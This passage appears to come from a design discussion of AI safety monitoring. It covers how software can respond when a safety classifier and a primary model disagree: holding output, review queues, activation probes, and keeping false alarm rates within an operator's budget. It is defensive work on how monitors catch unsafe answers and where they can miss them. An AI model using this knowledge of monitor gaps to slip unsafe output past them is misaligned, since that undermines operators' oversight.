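Different disagreements between the classifier and the primary model need different responses. If the classifier's score is near its threshold and the primary model is answering, the software could hold the text while a stronger check resolves the disagreement. If the classifier passes an answer that the primary model later rates unsafe in a fresh conversation, the user has probably already read it, so the case belongs in a review queue. A probe on the primary model's activations could provide an earlier signal, while the answer is still streaming.

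Each new reason to escalate adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier's threshold already produces the full 5% false alarm rate that the operator allows, adding an alarm for disagreement will push the total above 5%. The operator should therefore calibrate the combined rule on whole answers, counting an answer once if either signal sets off an alarm.
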